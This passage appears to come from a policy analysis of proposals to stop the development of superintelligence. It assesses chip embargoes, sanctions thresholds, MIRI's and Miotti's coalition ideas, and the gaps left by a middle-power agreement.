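An embargo would also leave both superpowers with the chips they already had. Suppose that a country needs 100 times its present effective computing power to build superintelligence, that its stock of chips would normally triple every year, and that better methods make each chip 2.8 times as effective every year, which is about the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Its effective computing power would then grow 8.4 times a year and reach the required level in a little over two years. If an embargo stopped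 its stock of chips from growing, this would take about four and a half years. These figures are only illustrative, and research would probably slow down too without new chips, but on these assumptions an embargo delays superintelligence by a couple of years and doesn't prevent it.

A supporter could reply that the coalition only has to change the superpowers' decisions. How large the sanctions must be depends on what those governments already believe. In the earlier model of the race, the leading government would refuse an agreement if it put the risk of catastrophe below about 6%. If it put the risk at 2%, then to change its decision, sanctions would have to cost it more than about 41% of what it thinks winning is worth. At 5%, the figure is 12%.

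A government that expects victory to bring permanent dominance will value victory so highly that no embargo could cause it losses equal to 41% of that value. Sanctions would matter most for a government that was already close to changing its mind.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that the promise of winning may attract some powerful actors so strongly that no threat will deter them, so countries that want to survive must make superintelligence impossible to build, not merely penalize attempts to build it. MIRI compares this to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union. The comparison helps explain why the United States and China might work together if both were frightened enough. It is less encouraging for middle powers, because the alliance that defeated Germany included the strongest countries in the world.

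Miotti's article for LBC suggests a different coalition, in which the United States and its allies would ban superintelligence at home, seek agreements with other countries one by one, and back those agreements with "credible deterrence" and the West's control over chips. He says this doesn't require a global regulator. The chip problem is much smaller here because the United States would be a member, but the approach works only if Washington decides to lead. It also seems to need fewer of the international institutions in the 2024 plan. It comes closer to strong countries imposing a rule on weaker ones, which the plan's summary had warned would create new dangers.

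### The failures these proposals cover

The middle-power proposal is the only ControlAI idea that sets out a full sequence of responses to a major power that never joins. It would also cover a member that resumed dangerous research, if the coalition's red lines applied to its own members. Fixing the penalties in advance would leave less room for delay. The coalition would work best if governments set it up before superintelligence looked close, and Alfour and colleagues stress that more extreme measures would be necessary later. By late 2026 no government had publicly proposed such a coalition, and companies in both superpowers were already using AI to do a good deal of their research.

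The proposals do much less about failures inside a country. If a legislature repealed its ban, campaigners following the Direct Institutional Plan would presumably try to persuade it again, which could take years. Neither proposal addresses the risk that a regulator becomes too friendly with the companies it oversees. The British amendment would help with a failed shutdown, but only if ministers were willing to use the power against a company the government wanted to attract.

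The agreement might also never take effect. If membership stopped at 15% of the world's population, the countries that had signed would have no obligations. A second, lower threshold could solve this. Once it was reached, members would start with less demanding measures, such as reporting their large data centres to each other and refusing to host projects that other members had banned. These steps would put little pressure on Washington or Beijing, but they would keep the companies from moving dangerous work to the countries that had signed.
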